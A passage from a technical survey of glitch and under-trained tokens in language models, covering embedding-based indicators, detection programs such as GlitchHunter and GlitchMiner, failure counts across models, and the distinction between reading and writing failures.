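Quemy didn't prompt these models, so the short embedding rows are only candidates for under-trained tokens. GLM-4.7 has the clearest candidates, with 485 input embeddings close to zero, 128 of them exactly zero. Its embedding table has 187 rows beyond the end of the tokenizer's vocabulary, so at least 298 of the 485 belong to actual vocabulary entries, though some of these may be reserved. The short rows in Qwen3.8-27B are harder to interpret because the vocabulary includes tokens for media other than text. In Gemma-4, every row has the same length by design, so a search has to rely on direction.

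DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why the rules shouldn't be applied mechanically. It has separate tables, so length should be the right indicator, but Quemy found a negative correlation (−0.29) between the length of a token's row and the token's frequency, and the shortest rows belong to frequent tokens. Quemy counted frequencies in a sample of English Wikipedia that contains only 44% of the model's vocabulary, so the result is weak evidence about tokens from code or other languages. It is still a good reason to compare length with cosine distance before trusting either.

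Which tokens have the lowest indicator values also depends on what the model is for. Chizhov and colleagues examined the 2% of each vocabulary with the lowest values and found that 93% of these tokens contained non-Latin characters in Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, and 61% did in CodeGemma 7B. In StarCoder2 3B, under 3% did, and 44% were whole or partial names of variables and functions.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a score that uses only the output table and needs no reference tokens. It starts with singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions for the table and orders them by how strongly the rows extend along them. For token v, the score adds up the contributions of all the directions:

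score(v) = S_1|U_v1| + S_2|U_v2| + … + S_d|U_vd|

S_k is the strength of direction k, U_vk is the token's share in it, and their product S_k U_vk is the token's coordinate along that direction. The score adds up the absolute values of these coordinates instead of their squares, so it is another measure of the output embedding's length.

Miyashita treats tokens more than two standard deviations below the average score as candidates. In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, 9,819 tokens (4.9% of the vocabulary) qualified. Reserved entries had the lowest scores, followed by a group that included Chinese lottery spam and "植物百科通", which Chinese and Japanese users already knew as a glitch token. But in Gemma-2-2B, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly single characters and control characters, which Miyashita suspects are redundant entries, not glitch tokens.

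Miyashita has not measured how many of the candidates fail, or how many failing tokens the score misses. The results for GPT-2 are a reason to doubt the score. Rare tokens in that model tend to have long output embeddings, so a search for short ones would tend to miss them.

### Where the weights mislead

An embedding's length depends on training details that developers often don't document. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, the embeddings of unseen tokens don't shrink to zero, but low lengths still predicted under-training well. The forum post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* argued from the open-weight model's parameters that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. One commenter objected that many factors affect embedding length, and that treating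 short embeddings as a sign of unused tokens assumes weight decay and separate input and output embedding tables. The objection applies to any model whose training setup is unpublished.

Cosine distance depends on the choice of reference tokens. Some untrained tokens are easy to find, such as those for the byte values F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text, and, in many models, reserved entries or spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo also expected tokens such as "<mask>" to be untrained, but many appeared to have occurred in training, probably because code and guides about language models contain them as ordinary text.

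A single bad reference can make under-trained tokens harder to separate from trained ones. Suppose the user in the earlier example had taken (1, 0) and, by mistake, the trained token (0.2, 0.8) as references. Then u_ref would be (0.6, 0.4). The under-trained token's distance, at (0.9, 0.1), would rise from 0.006 to 0.11, and the trained token's distance would fall from 0.76 to 0.26.

Researchers who train their own models can avoid this by adding reference tokens that never occur in the training data. Chizhov and colleagues added three. *MUTANT* (2025), which presents a tokenizer for Indian languages, describes the same approach for one-billion-parameter Llama models with a shared table. In a shared table, the embeddings of these tokens must change during training, contrary to what Chizhov and colleagues write, because training the output layer updates every row. The tokens still work as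 references, since other unseen tokens get nearly the same updates.

Some tokens appear only in a model's input. A start-of-text marker, for example, may open every training document without ever being the correct next token. Its input embedding is well trained, but its output embedding may look like that of an unused token, and the model won't produce it in a repetition test. Jamba v0.1 has such a marker. The indicators show that it occurred in training, but its highest probability in the repetition prompts was about one in a hundred million. For tokens like this, the length of the input embedding is a better guide to whether the token was trained than cosine distance or the repetition prompts.

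The prompts can also give misleading results when a model is strongly biased toward one language. A model that keeps translating a foreign word into English will give the original a low probability even if the word's tokens are well trained.

Land and Bartolo tested only models that use BPE. The main alternative, Unigram, starts with a large vocabulary and removes entries, so it doesn't leave behind fragments of merged tokens. Developers can also train a Unigram model on randomly varied tokenizations, which gives rare pieces more training. A user could compute the indicators for such a model, since they require only embedding tables, but Land and Bartolo's results don't show how well they would work.

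Outsiders can't compute either indicator for closed models, so in 2024 Land and Bartolo found candidate tokens in other ways. Several open models use or extend the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they tried tokens that had failed in those models on OpenAI's. For Claude 2, whose tokenizer Anthropic had made available, they looked for long tokens inside even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" in "iCandidateFaciNum". They put the candidates into a list of supposed passwords and asked each model to reformat the list without changing any of them.

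OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many of the candidates, and Claude 2.1 failed on some. None of the Claude 2 candidates caused problems in Claude 3, which appears to have a different tokenizer. Borrowed candidates can reveal some failures, but they cover only a small part of the vocabulary. A failure also doesn't prove that the closed model rarely saw the token in training.

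## Finding problem tokens by testing behaviour

The search in the previous section looks for signs that a model rarely saw a token in training. Other researchers start from the failures and look for glitch tokens, whatever their cause. Testing every entry in the vocabulary is the most thorough method, but it is slow. It took Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) an average of six hours per model on eight open models in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. Two of the programs described here therefore try to find the failures by testing only part of the vocabulary.

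### Searching clusters of similar tokens

Li and colleagues noticed that the input embeddings of glitch tokens tend to lie close together. Their program, GlitchHunter, uses this to narrow the search:

1. Connect each token to the 50 tokens with the nearest embeddings, which gives a graph of the whole vocabulary.
2. Split the graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with strong connections inside and weak connections to the rest.
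3. Test 5% of the tokens in each cluster and drop the clusters where no tested token fails.
4. Build a new graph from the remaining tokens and repeat until no more clusters drop out.

The tokens left at the end are the program's answer. (The published threshold for keeping a cluster is a failure rate of at least 0, which every cluster meets. Li and colleagues presumably meant at least one failure.)

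The strength of a connection depends on the distance d between the two embeddings:

weight = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

Here ρ is the distance from the token to its nearest neighbor, so the nearest neighbor always gets a weight of 1. The program sets σ separately for each token so that its 50 weights add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. A token can therefore have strong connections even if its neighbors are far away.

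Based on the times listed for each model, GlitchHunter took 83 minutes on average, compared with 365 for testing every token, and processed about a quarter as much text. Li and colleagues report a precision of 99.4%, meaning almost all the tokens it returned were glitch tokens, and a recall of 63.2%, meaning it found just under two thirds of all glitch tokens. One likely reason for the misses is that it tests only a sample of each cluster. If a cluster has 40 tokens and four are glitch tokens, the program tests two, and there is an 81% chance that both are normal.

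These figures are open to doubt. As a baseline, Li and colleagues picked half of each vocabulary at random, which should find half of the glitch tokens, but they report a recall of 39%. The near-perfect precision is also surprising, because the program keeps whole clusters after testing a twentieth of their tokens. A later comparison found far lower precision.

### Searching for uncertain predictions

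That comparison comes from Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, who suspected that glitch tokens leave a model unsure what to write. Their program, also called GlitchMiner, asks the model to repeat a token and supplies the start of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark. The next token should then be the one in the request. The program measures the model's uncertainty at that point as entropy:

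H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

The sum is over all possible next tokens. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.06 if the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 2.3 if it gives ten tokens 10% each.

Running the model on every token to find the highest entropies would save nothing, so GlitchMiner estimates most of them. It runs the model on one token, the pivot, and computes the gradient g of the entropy with respect to the pivot's input embedding. The gradient shows how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly in any direction. For another token t, the estimate is

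H(t) ≈ H(pivot) + g · (e_t − e_pivot)

Suppose the pivot's entropy is 2.0 and g is (0.5, −1). A token whose embedding differs from the pivot's by (0.2, −0.1) gets an estimate of 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2, and one that differs by (−0.2, 0.1) gets 1.8. The program would test the first token before the second.

Such straight-line estimates are reliable only over short distances, so GlitchMiner considers just the 32 untested tokens nearest the pivot and tests the eight with the highest estimates. It also computes the true entropy of those eight, makes the token with the highest entropy the new pivot, and repeats the process. When Wu and colleagues had it search the whole vocabulary at once, it found far fewer glitch tokens.

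High entropy only makes a token a candidate. To count as a glitch token, it must also fail three differently worded prompts that ask the model to repeat it. It fails a prompt if the model gives another token the highest probability of coming next. Wu and colleagues require all three failures because the result can depend on a prompt's wording.

They gave GlitchMiner, GlitchHunter and Land and Bartolo's magikarp the same budget of 2,000 tokens per model and counted the glitch tokens each one found:

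| Model | GlitchHunter | magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

On average, 49% of GlitchMiner's candidates were glitch tokens, compared with 44% for magikarp and 4% for GlitchHunter. Li and colleagues had reported 99.4% for GlitchHunter. The stricter rule explains some of that gap, but GlitchMiner found four times as many glitch tokens in Llama 2 under the same rule.

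GlitchMiner's lead over magikarp is modest, and magikarp did better on the first 1,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 (664 against 568). Wu and colleagues describe magikarp as a ranking by embedding length. If they ranked by length even for Gemma, which has a shared embedding table, the comparison may underrate magikarp on that model.

Searching by entropy can miss glitch tokens, because entropy is just as low when a model assigns 99% probability to the wrong token as when it assigns 99% to the right one. *GlitchMiner* doesn't report what share of all glitch tokens its program finds, so it is unclear how many it misses for this reason. *GlitchProber* (2024) instead trains a classifier on the model's internal activations and reports an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.86 on five models.

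### Testing the whole vocabulary

GlitchQuiz, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, present as more thorough than earlier detectors, uses three kinds of test. Li and colleagues had used the same three. For the token "rastructure", a fragment of "Infrastructure", they are:

- **Repetition:** return the string. The answer must match it byte for byte.
- **Spelling:** list its characters in order, from r to e.
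- **Length:** count its characters. The correct answer is 11.

Tang, Qi and colleagues ran these tests on every vocabulary entry of ten models for *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), a paper on repairing glitch tokens. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests on it, as Qwen3.8-27B did with "rastructure".

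Precision and recall don't apply to this kind of exhaustive test, because the test itself defines which tokens are glitch tokens. Its drawback is the number of prompts it needs, about 745,000 to run three tests on each of Qwen3.8-27B's 248,320 vocabulary entries.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fail repetition | Fail at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
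| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 (9.0%) | 48,287 (18.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 17,377 (7.0%) | 31,040 (12.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 18,444 (7.4%) | 35,261 (14.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |
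| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 11,126 (8.6%) | 20,426 (15.8%) |

Only the repetition column measures copying. A model can copy a token correctly without knowing which letters it contains, because the induction head described earlier doesn't use them. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens, depending on the model, failed only the length test.

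Tang and colleagues argue that these length failures mostly reflect problems with particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the test. But some strings are harder to count than others, and a comparison of the two Llama models, which share a vocabulary, suggests that general skill matters a good deal. The larger model has 14% fewer repetition failures than the smaller one, but 43% fewer tokens that pass the repetition test and fail the spelling or length test.

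### Why the counts differ

Even the repetition column, at 6.8% to 9.6%, is far above the 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary that Land and Bartolo typically confirmed as under-trained. Their rule is much harder to meet. Suppose a model asked to repeat "w" gives "o" a 60% probability and "w" 30%. Under greedy decoding it writes "o" and fails, but Land and Bartolo's rule would not confirm "w" as under-trained, because 30% is far above the 1% threshold.

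The search's 2% cutoff can't be the main reason for the gap, because testing nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary still confirmed only 0.4% of the tokens.

Four studies of Llama 2 7B's 32,000-entry vocabulary show how much the method can change the count of problem tokens. One of them, *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026), used a single repetition prompt. Land and Bartolo's figure is for Llama 2 7B itself, and the other three are for its chat version.

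| Study | What counts as a failure | Tokens tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every prompt | 639 | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Not the most probable next token in any of three prompts | 2,000 | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | Wrong answer in at least one of three tasks | Whole vocabulary | About 1,800 to 2,300 |
| Fan and colleagues | Wrong answer to one repetition prompt | 31,771 | 4,743 |

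The range for Li and colleagues is an estimate from their published results, and it is wide because their recall figures are inconsistent.

In the last two rows, Fan and colleagues counted about twice as many failures as Li and colleagues. This is surprising because Fan and colleagues tested only repetition, which is one of Li and colleagues' three tasks, so they should have found fewer. The prompts may explain the difference, since Li and colleagues' prompts contain worked examples and Fan and colleagues' prompt does not. There is a similar gap for Mistral 7B, where Li and colleagues' results imply roughly 800 to 1,000 glitch tokens and *GlitchPatch* lists 6,240. Both count any token that fails at least one task, but they may have tested different versions of the model.

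These broader counts include many tokens that are not under-trained. Quemy found 3,924 tokens with short input embeddings in Qwen3.8-27B. Even if all of them failed the repetition test, they would account for less than a quarter of the 16,884 failures. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up, on average, 2.1% to 3.4% of the text in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Rare tokens could hardly make up that much ordinary text. Their list also includes everyday words such as the German "wurden" ("were") and the Italian "marzo" ("March").

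Glitch tokens also differ considerably even between closely related models. The 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 have the same vocabulary and, according to Li and colleagues, the same training data. Yet only 34% of the tokens that were glitch tokens in at least one of these models were glitch tokens in both.

### False positives

Some of these failures don't mean the model can't copy the token. In a separate copying task, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models, and the models copied 39.5% of them correctly. This is unsurprising because many of the tokens had failed only the spelling or length test, but failures on the repetition test can also be misleading.

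Li and colleagues counted GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word as a failure. Refusals and similar replies had little effect on the totals, since they made up 1% of GPT-4's repetition failures and none of those in the other six models.

Confusing prompts are probably a bigger problem. In 16% to 28% of the repetition failures, depending on the model, the model repeated part of the request or asked for clarification. Another 30% to 80% involved tokens made entirely of punctuation and other symbols, which can be hard to tell apart from the prompt's own punctuation. In the spelling task, GPT-4 replied that the string was empty when given a token consisting of a quotation mark, a comma and a line break. The prompt puts each string in quotation marks, so the token's own quotation mark may have looked like the closing one.

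A model may also translate a word, as Land and Bartolo warned, or answer with its meaning. In Li and colleagues' tests, Vicuna-13B answered "Longrightarrow", the name of the arrow that means "implies" in mathematics, with "consequently". The model seems to have recognized the token, so this is hardly a reading failure.

Many tokens begin with a space, and a model that drops the space fails a test that requires a byte-for-byte match. Returning "davidjl" for " davidjl" counts as a copy error, even though most users would never notice. In *GlitchPatch*, over 90% of each vocabulary passed the repetition test, so most tokens that begin with a space can't have failed this way, but dropped spaces could still account for some of the failures.

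Rules based on the next token have the opposite problem and can reject a perfect copy. If a model writes "Mediabestanden" correctly but in several tokens instead of one, the first token is not the one that Wu and colleagues' rule requires.

Tokens that can't be shown as text are hard to test. Land and Bartolo, Wu and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues exclude them. Tang and colleagues keep them and use whatever part of the token can be decoded. If nothing can be decoded, the model has to list and count the bytes, which is a stranger task than spelling a word. This choice hardly matters in Llama 2, where Fan and colleagues removed only two undecodable tokens. It matters more for vocabularies built from bytes, which can contain many fragments of characters.

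Wu and colleagues flag a token only if several prompts fail, which removes errors caused by the wording of one prompt. This doesn't help if the model refuses every time, or always translates or splits the token.

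## What happens when a model is asked to repeat an under-trained token

When users first noticed the problem in early 2023, ChatGPT repeatedly returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " Smartstocks" as "Followers". A few weeks later it returned " Smartstocks" as "406", and later still it stopped right after the opening quotation mark. An older OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family often answered with evasions such as "I can't hear you", or spelled out an unrelated word. Its answers to the same prompt sometimes varied even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. This can happen when several tokens are almost equally probable, because tiny rounding differences can change which one ranks first.

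The token " davidjl" still caused errors after OpenAI changed its tokenizer. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, June 2023) described GPT-4 treating it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". GPT-3.5 returned "AndHashCode" for "SmartyHeaderCode", according to the forum post *SmartyHeaderCode*.

The forum post *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, from January 2025, is a more systematic record. Its author asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat each of 70,698 vocabulary entries, using two differently worded prompts, then checked the failures by hand. When asked to repeat " Nameeee", the model returned an arrow, an emoji or the letters "MR". The author had first removed tokens with nonstandard characters, which excluded the Chinese part of the vocabulary.

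Land and Bartolo's 2024 password tests on closed models produced similar failures. OpenAI models older than GPT-4o replaced some passwords with invented strings and then couldn't distinguish them from the originals, or kept repeating themselves. Mistral Medium failed on tokens that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits a leak suggesting that Mistral had built it from a Llama 2 model. Mistral Large sometimes answered with control tokens instead of text.

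Newer OpenAI models still have such tokens. According to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, from September 2025, GPT-5 could not repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and instead wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

### Kinds of wrong answers

Li and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of seven models into five groups, which they call symptoms. The last column of this table gives the lowest and highest share among the seven models.

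| Symptom | What the model writes | Example | Share of repetition failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Nearly the right string | GPT-3.5 returned "romatic" as "romantic" | 2–27% |
| Incapacity | A statement that it can't do the task | GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word | 0–1% |
| Hallucinatory completion | Something unrelated or wrongly related | Llama 2 7B returned "boldsymbol" as "enburg" | 1–16% |
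| Question repetition | Part of the request, or a request for clarification | GPT-3.5 returned "BundleOrNil" as "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" | 16–28% |
| Random characters | Wrong symbols, for a token that contains no letters | GPT-4 returned "]!=" as "]=!=" | 30–80% |

It is hard to infer causes from these groups. Whether an answer is classed as "random characters" depends partly on the token. GPT-4's "]=!=" is in that group, but it is the right string with one extra character, and it would have been classed as a spelling mistake if the token had been made of letters. Silence and endless loops are among the best-known symptoms, but they don't have groups of their own.

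In the mildest failures, the model completes a word fragment instead of repeating it. DeepSeek-V3 returned "CHANTABILITY" as "MERCHANTABILITY" and "etheless" as "nonetheless". In early 2023 researchers ran GPT-3's entire vocabulary of 50,257 tokens through repetition prompts and narrowed the problem tokens to 374. They classed 241 of these as merely confused, and many were fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT returned as "physics".

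In these cases the model has clearly identified the fragment. It can probably write the fragment too, since "MERCHANTABILITY" may well end in the token "CHANTABILITY". *SmartyHeaderCode* suggests that the context is the problem. The token "innitus", for example, almost always follows a "t" in training, so a prompt that puts it at the start of a word is very unusual. This explanation works even for a fragment that the model has seen many times.

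Evasions and silence look more like responses to missing input. For example, "I can't hear you" would be a sensible reply to a request to repeat what's in quotation marks if there were nothing between them. GPT-4 mostly acted as if "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl" weren't there, and GPT-3.5 repeated "HelloAPolynomial" as "Hello".

A commenter on *SmartyHeaderCode* suggested that a model may also write nothing because the token that ends the answer scores highest when the right token and its neighbors all have very low scores. Land and Bartolo found a token in the GPT-4o models that seems to trigger this end-of-text token. The commenter proposed testing the idea by preventing the model from ending its answer and seeing whether it then writes the missing token. If that token's score is very low, though, the model would probably write some other token instead.

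An unrelated word such as "distribute" is the hardest answer to interpret, because the model may have failed to identify the token, or identified it but been unable to write it.

### Reading failures

In a reading failure, the input embedding contains nothing that attention can use to identify the token. If two tokens had the same input embedding, the model would compute the same probabilities whichever one was in the prompt. It would then give the same answer for both, so it could repeat at most one correctly.

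Real under-trained tokens rarely have identical input embeddings, but their embeddings can be nearly identical, like the near-zero ones described earlier. Attention can still find the right position in the source, but the information it retrieves from there could match any of these tokens.

A model asked to repeat an under-trained token has to guess it from the context. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, for example, calls "referentziak", "Kapunoang" and "kinadul" blank slates, because the model usually replaces them with a word that would fit the context or a copy of the previous word, or leaves them out.

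How DeepSeek reads the token " Nameeee" also depends on the surrounding text. Asked who "John Nameeee" was, it gave answers including John McCain and John the Baptist. It read a request for "Nameeee plus Nameeee" as "one plus one" or "¼ plus ¼".

Different tokens can also produce the same wrong answer. " Nameeee", "EDMFunc" and "kasarangang" all sometimes came back as "►▼", which suggests that the model couldn't tell them apart. In Land and Bartolo's password tests, one model warned the user that the second and third passwords were identical to the first, though all three were different. This is weaker evidence because the model had already written its own copy of the passwords and may have been describing that copy.

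Reading can also fail only partly, when the model has some information about a token but not enough to pick out the exact string. "Kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. DeepSeek often replaced it with words beginning with K or with terms related to temperature, perhaps because Cebuano Wikipedia uses the word when describing climates. It replaced "everydaycalculation" with the names of other mathematics tools, such as "percentcalc". "FullEDMFunc" is a single token, yet its replacements usually kept "Full", as in "FullMoon" and "FullMesh".

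GPT-4's versions of " davidjl" may be another partial reading. "JDL" and "jndl" each contain three of its letters, and "jspb" contains one. With so few examples, some of the overlap could be chance.

These observations do not include DeepSeek's embeddings. The author guesses that the blank slates rarely or never occurred in the training data. Their behavior fits that guess, but confirming it would require the weights or token counts.

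### Writing failures

Suppose attention has retrieved the right token. The model still has to give it a higher logit than any other token. In an invented example with only two candidates, a normal token has a logit of 12 and its rival has a logit of 5. Softmax gives the normal token a probability of

e¹² / (e¹² + e⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.999

Now replace the normal token with an untrained one that has a logit of −9. Its probability is

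e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁵) = 1 / (1 + e¹⁴) ≈ 0.0000008

That is about one in a million. The untrained token would need another 14 points just to draw level with its rival.

As explained earlier, training pushes the logits of unseen tokens down. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model learns a constant vector for this purpose. The final vector h contains this constant, c, in every context, and the output embeddings of unseen tokens line up with it so as to produce strongly negative scores. If r is everything else in h, including what attention has retrieved, then

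logit(i) = w_i · h = w_i · c + w_i · r

For the untrained token in the example, the constant part might contribute −12 and the retrieved part 3, for a total of −9. For a normal token, these parts might contribute 0 and 12, for a total of 12. The retrieved part is larger for the normal token because training taught the model to retrieve vectors that match the output embeddings of normal tokens, but never rewarded such a match for the unseen token.

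Collapsed output embeddings add a second obstacle. Suppose a hundred unused tokens have identical output embeddings. Their logits are then equal in every context, so none of them can get a probability above 1%, however high the model raises their shared logit.

The start-of-text marker in Jamba v0.1 is the clearest case of a writing failure without a reading failure. It is the only one of the model's special tokens that looks trained, yet its highest probability in the repetition prompts was about 10⁻⁸. If one other token had almost all of the remaining probability, the marker's logit was about 18 lower than that token's, since ln(10⁸) ≈ 18.4.

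Jamba's probabilities are often unusually close to one, possibly because it combines a transformer with another architecture. Its probability of 10⁻⁸ therefore can't be compared directly with other models' probabilities. The evidence that Jamba can read the marker comes from its embeddings, and Land and Bartolo didn't ask the model what the marker was.

The opposite case, a reading failure without a writing failure, should be much rarer. In ordinary training text, the token to be predicted at one position is part of the input at the next, so a token with a well-trained output embedding has usually had its input embedding trained too. An ordinary vocabulary entry that hardly ever occurs gets little useful training for either embedding, so both failures are likely. Repairing only its output embedding wouldn't help if the model still couldn't identify the token in its input.

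### Tests that separate the two

A repetition test requires the model to both read the token and write it, so failing it doesn't show which step went wrong. Other tasks need only one of the two steps:

| Task | If only reading fails | If only writing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the token | Fails | Fails, unless the model writes the same text in smaller tokens |
| Spell it letter by letter | Fails | Can succeed |
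| Choose its meaning from a list | Does no better than guessing | Can succeed |
| Describe or translate it | Fails, or guesses from the context | Can succeed |
| Name it from a description | Can succeed | Fails, unless the model writes the same text in smaller tokens |

In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to write the letter of an option, so the token's own output score doesn't matter. The options should be meanings, because if the token itself were an option, the model might pick it just by matching the two occurrences. The surrounding text also shouldn't reveal the answer, since DeepSeek can fill in " Nameeee" from context.

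Success in repeating a token is more informative than failure, because a model can't repeat a token without identifying it. According to *SmartyHeaderCode*, GPT could generally repeat programming terms such as "edTextBox" and "legalArgumentException" but sometimes misspelled them when asked to write them letter by letter. Those misspellings therefore weren't caused by a failure to identify the tokens.

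When asked to repeat the token "APolynomial", GPT-3.5 returned "A polynomial", but it spelled the token correctly letter by letter. It must have had information about the token's letters, so a complete failure to read the token is unlikely. A low output score could explain why the model wrote the phrase in other tokens, but it may instead have corrected what looked like a missing space. The evidence is also limited to a few recorded answers rather than a controlled test.

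*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* tested translation on a larger scale. It used GPT-oss's embeddings to choose Chinese tokens from the tokenizer GPT-oss shares with GPT-5, then asked each model four times to translate each token and name its language. Claude 4, included as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases weren't too difficult. Of the 49 entries in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right all four times and 19 wrong all four times. GPT-5 mini got only 4 right all four times.

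GPT-5 can evidently read the 18 tokens it always translated correctly. The 19 it never translated are good candidates for reading failures, though a model might identify a token without having learned its meaning. The post doesn't report whether GPT-5 could repeat these tokens. If it failed to repeat one that it always translated correctly, that would suggest a writing failure.

The Abkhaz word from the start of this section is a less clear case. "People" is close to "population", so GPT-5 had picked up some of the word's meaning. It may have identified the exact word but been unable to write it, or the word's input embedding may have conveyed only a vague idea of people. Asking the model to choose between "population", "people", "nation" and "crowd" could help distinguish these possibilities, especially if it chose correctly with the options in different orders.

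These tests are valid only if the model receives the token being tested, and surrounding characters can change how the tokenizer splits a string. A commenter on *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* pointed out that "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is a single token, but putting it in quotation marks splits it into several. The post's prompts used quotation marks, so they missed this token. DeepSeek's chat website also removes spaces at the start and end of a message, so a user who types only " Nameeee" there sends a different token.

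Dropped spaces can also spoil the answers, so Land and Bartolo put a label before some passwords to keep the strings from starting with a space.

### Strange output from ordinary text

Under-trained tokens aren't the only cause of strange output. Li and colleagues found that answers to prompts with glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens, so rambling and repetition do often accompany glitch tokens. But in the 2026 forum thread *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "are" about a thousand times during a long reasoning session. "Are" is one of the most common words in English, so it is very unlikely to be under-trained.

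DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model r1 sometimes fall into loops even when the conversation contains no glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* reports one bizarre answer to "Espesye" that could not be reproduced, and the model could generally repeat the token. A single looping answer from DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that a particular token is a glitch token.

In July 2026, users found a different problem with Claude Opus 5. A short message such as "see the below" followed by a dash could make it write long, unrelated texts, including imaginary conversations between a user and an assistant. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) suggests that the model took the message for an unfinished prompt and continued it. When asked where the text had come from, the model consistently attributed it to the user. One commenter got this behavior in about 70% of attempts, while others couldn't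 reproduce it.

A line of spaced dashes had a similar effect. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes 649 trials and cites a user whose screenshots show replies that begin with a colon, as if in the middle of someone else's sentence. That user also suspected that the model had treated the message as unfinished. This explanation fits the outputs well and doesn't involve an under-trained token. The users weren't asking for a copy, and the words and dashes in their messages were ordinary.

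Changing how the tokenizer splits a string without changing its letters gives better evidence that a particular token causes the error. Li and colleagues did this with an older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003. When they asked about the game studio Nitrome, the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. When they deleted the space between "The" and "Nitrome", the tokenizer produced the single token " TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry instead.

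## When the source and the copy are cut into different tokens

An induction head copies tokens, not letters, so it works only if the text is tokenized the same way in the source and the copy. The same letters can be split into different tokens in the two places, even when every token is common and well trained.

### How the surroundings change the tokens

GPT-2's public tokenizer splits text into chunks before it applies any merges. A chunk of letters can begin with one space, but it can't include a quotation mark or a tab, and merges can't cross from one chunk into another.

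| Where the letters "the" appear | Tokens | Vocabulary numbers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of a text | "the" | 1169 |
| After a space | " the" | 262 |
| After a quotation mark | quotation mark, "the" | 1, 1169 |
| After a tab | tab, "the" | 197, 1169 |
| In a prompt that stops at "th", once the model adds "e" | "th", "e" | 400, 68 |

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists "th", "e" among short non-canonical token sequences, meaning that GPT-2's tokenizer would cut the same text differently. The sequence can still occur because the software tokenizes the prompt before the model adds to it, and doesn't go back to merge tokens where the prompt meets the model's output.

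Many other tokenizers let punctuation marks merge with each other, so a closing parenthesis and a colon in program code can be one token. For the same reason, quotation marks can split a string that starts with punctuation, such as DeepSeek's "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT".

A mismatch can also arise when software turns a model's answer into text and later tokenizes that text again. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that writes " no" and "body", which the tokenizer later encodes as the single token " nobody". They generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths with three 7-billion-parameter models. Fewer than 0.6% of tokens changed, but 34% to 66% of the 400-token texts had at least one change. So when a user asks a model to copy something from its own earlier answer, the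 tokens in the source may differ from the ones the model wrote.

### Why the promoted token may not fit

GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary contains "Th" and "ing". GPT-2 numbers its merged tokens in the order it learned them, and "hing" (token 722) comes before "Th" (token 817). The tokenizer therefore joins "h" and "ing" first, which leaves no "h" to form "Th".

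Suppose the source contains "Thing" in quotation marks, and the prompt ends with an unfinished copy that has got as far as "Th":

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Source | "T", "hing" |
| Copy so far | "Th" |
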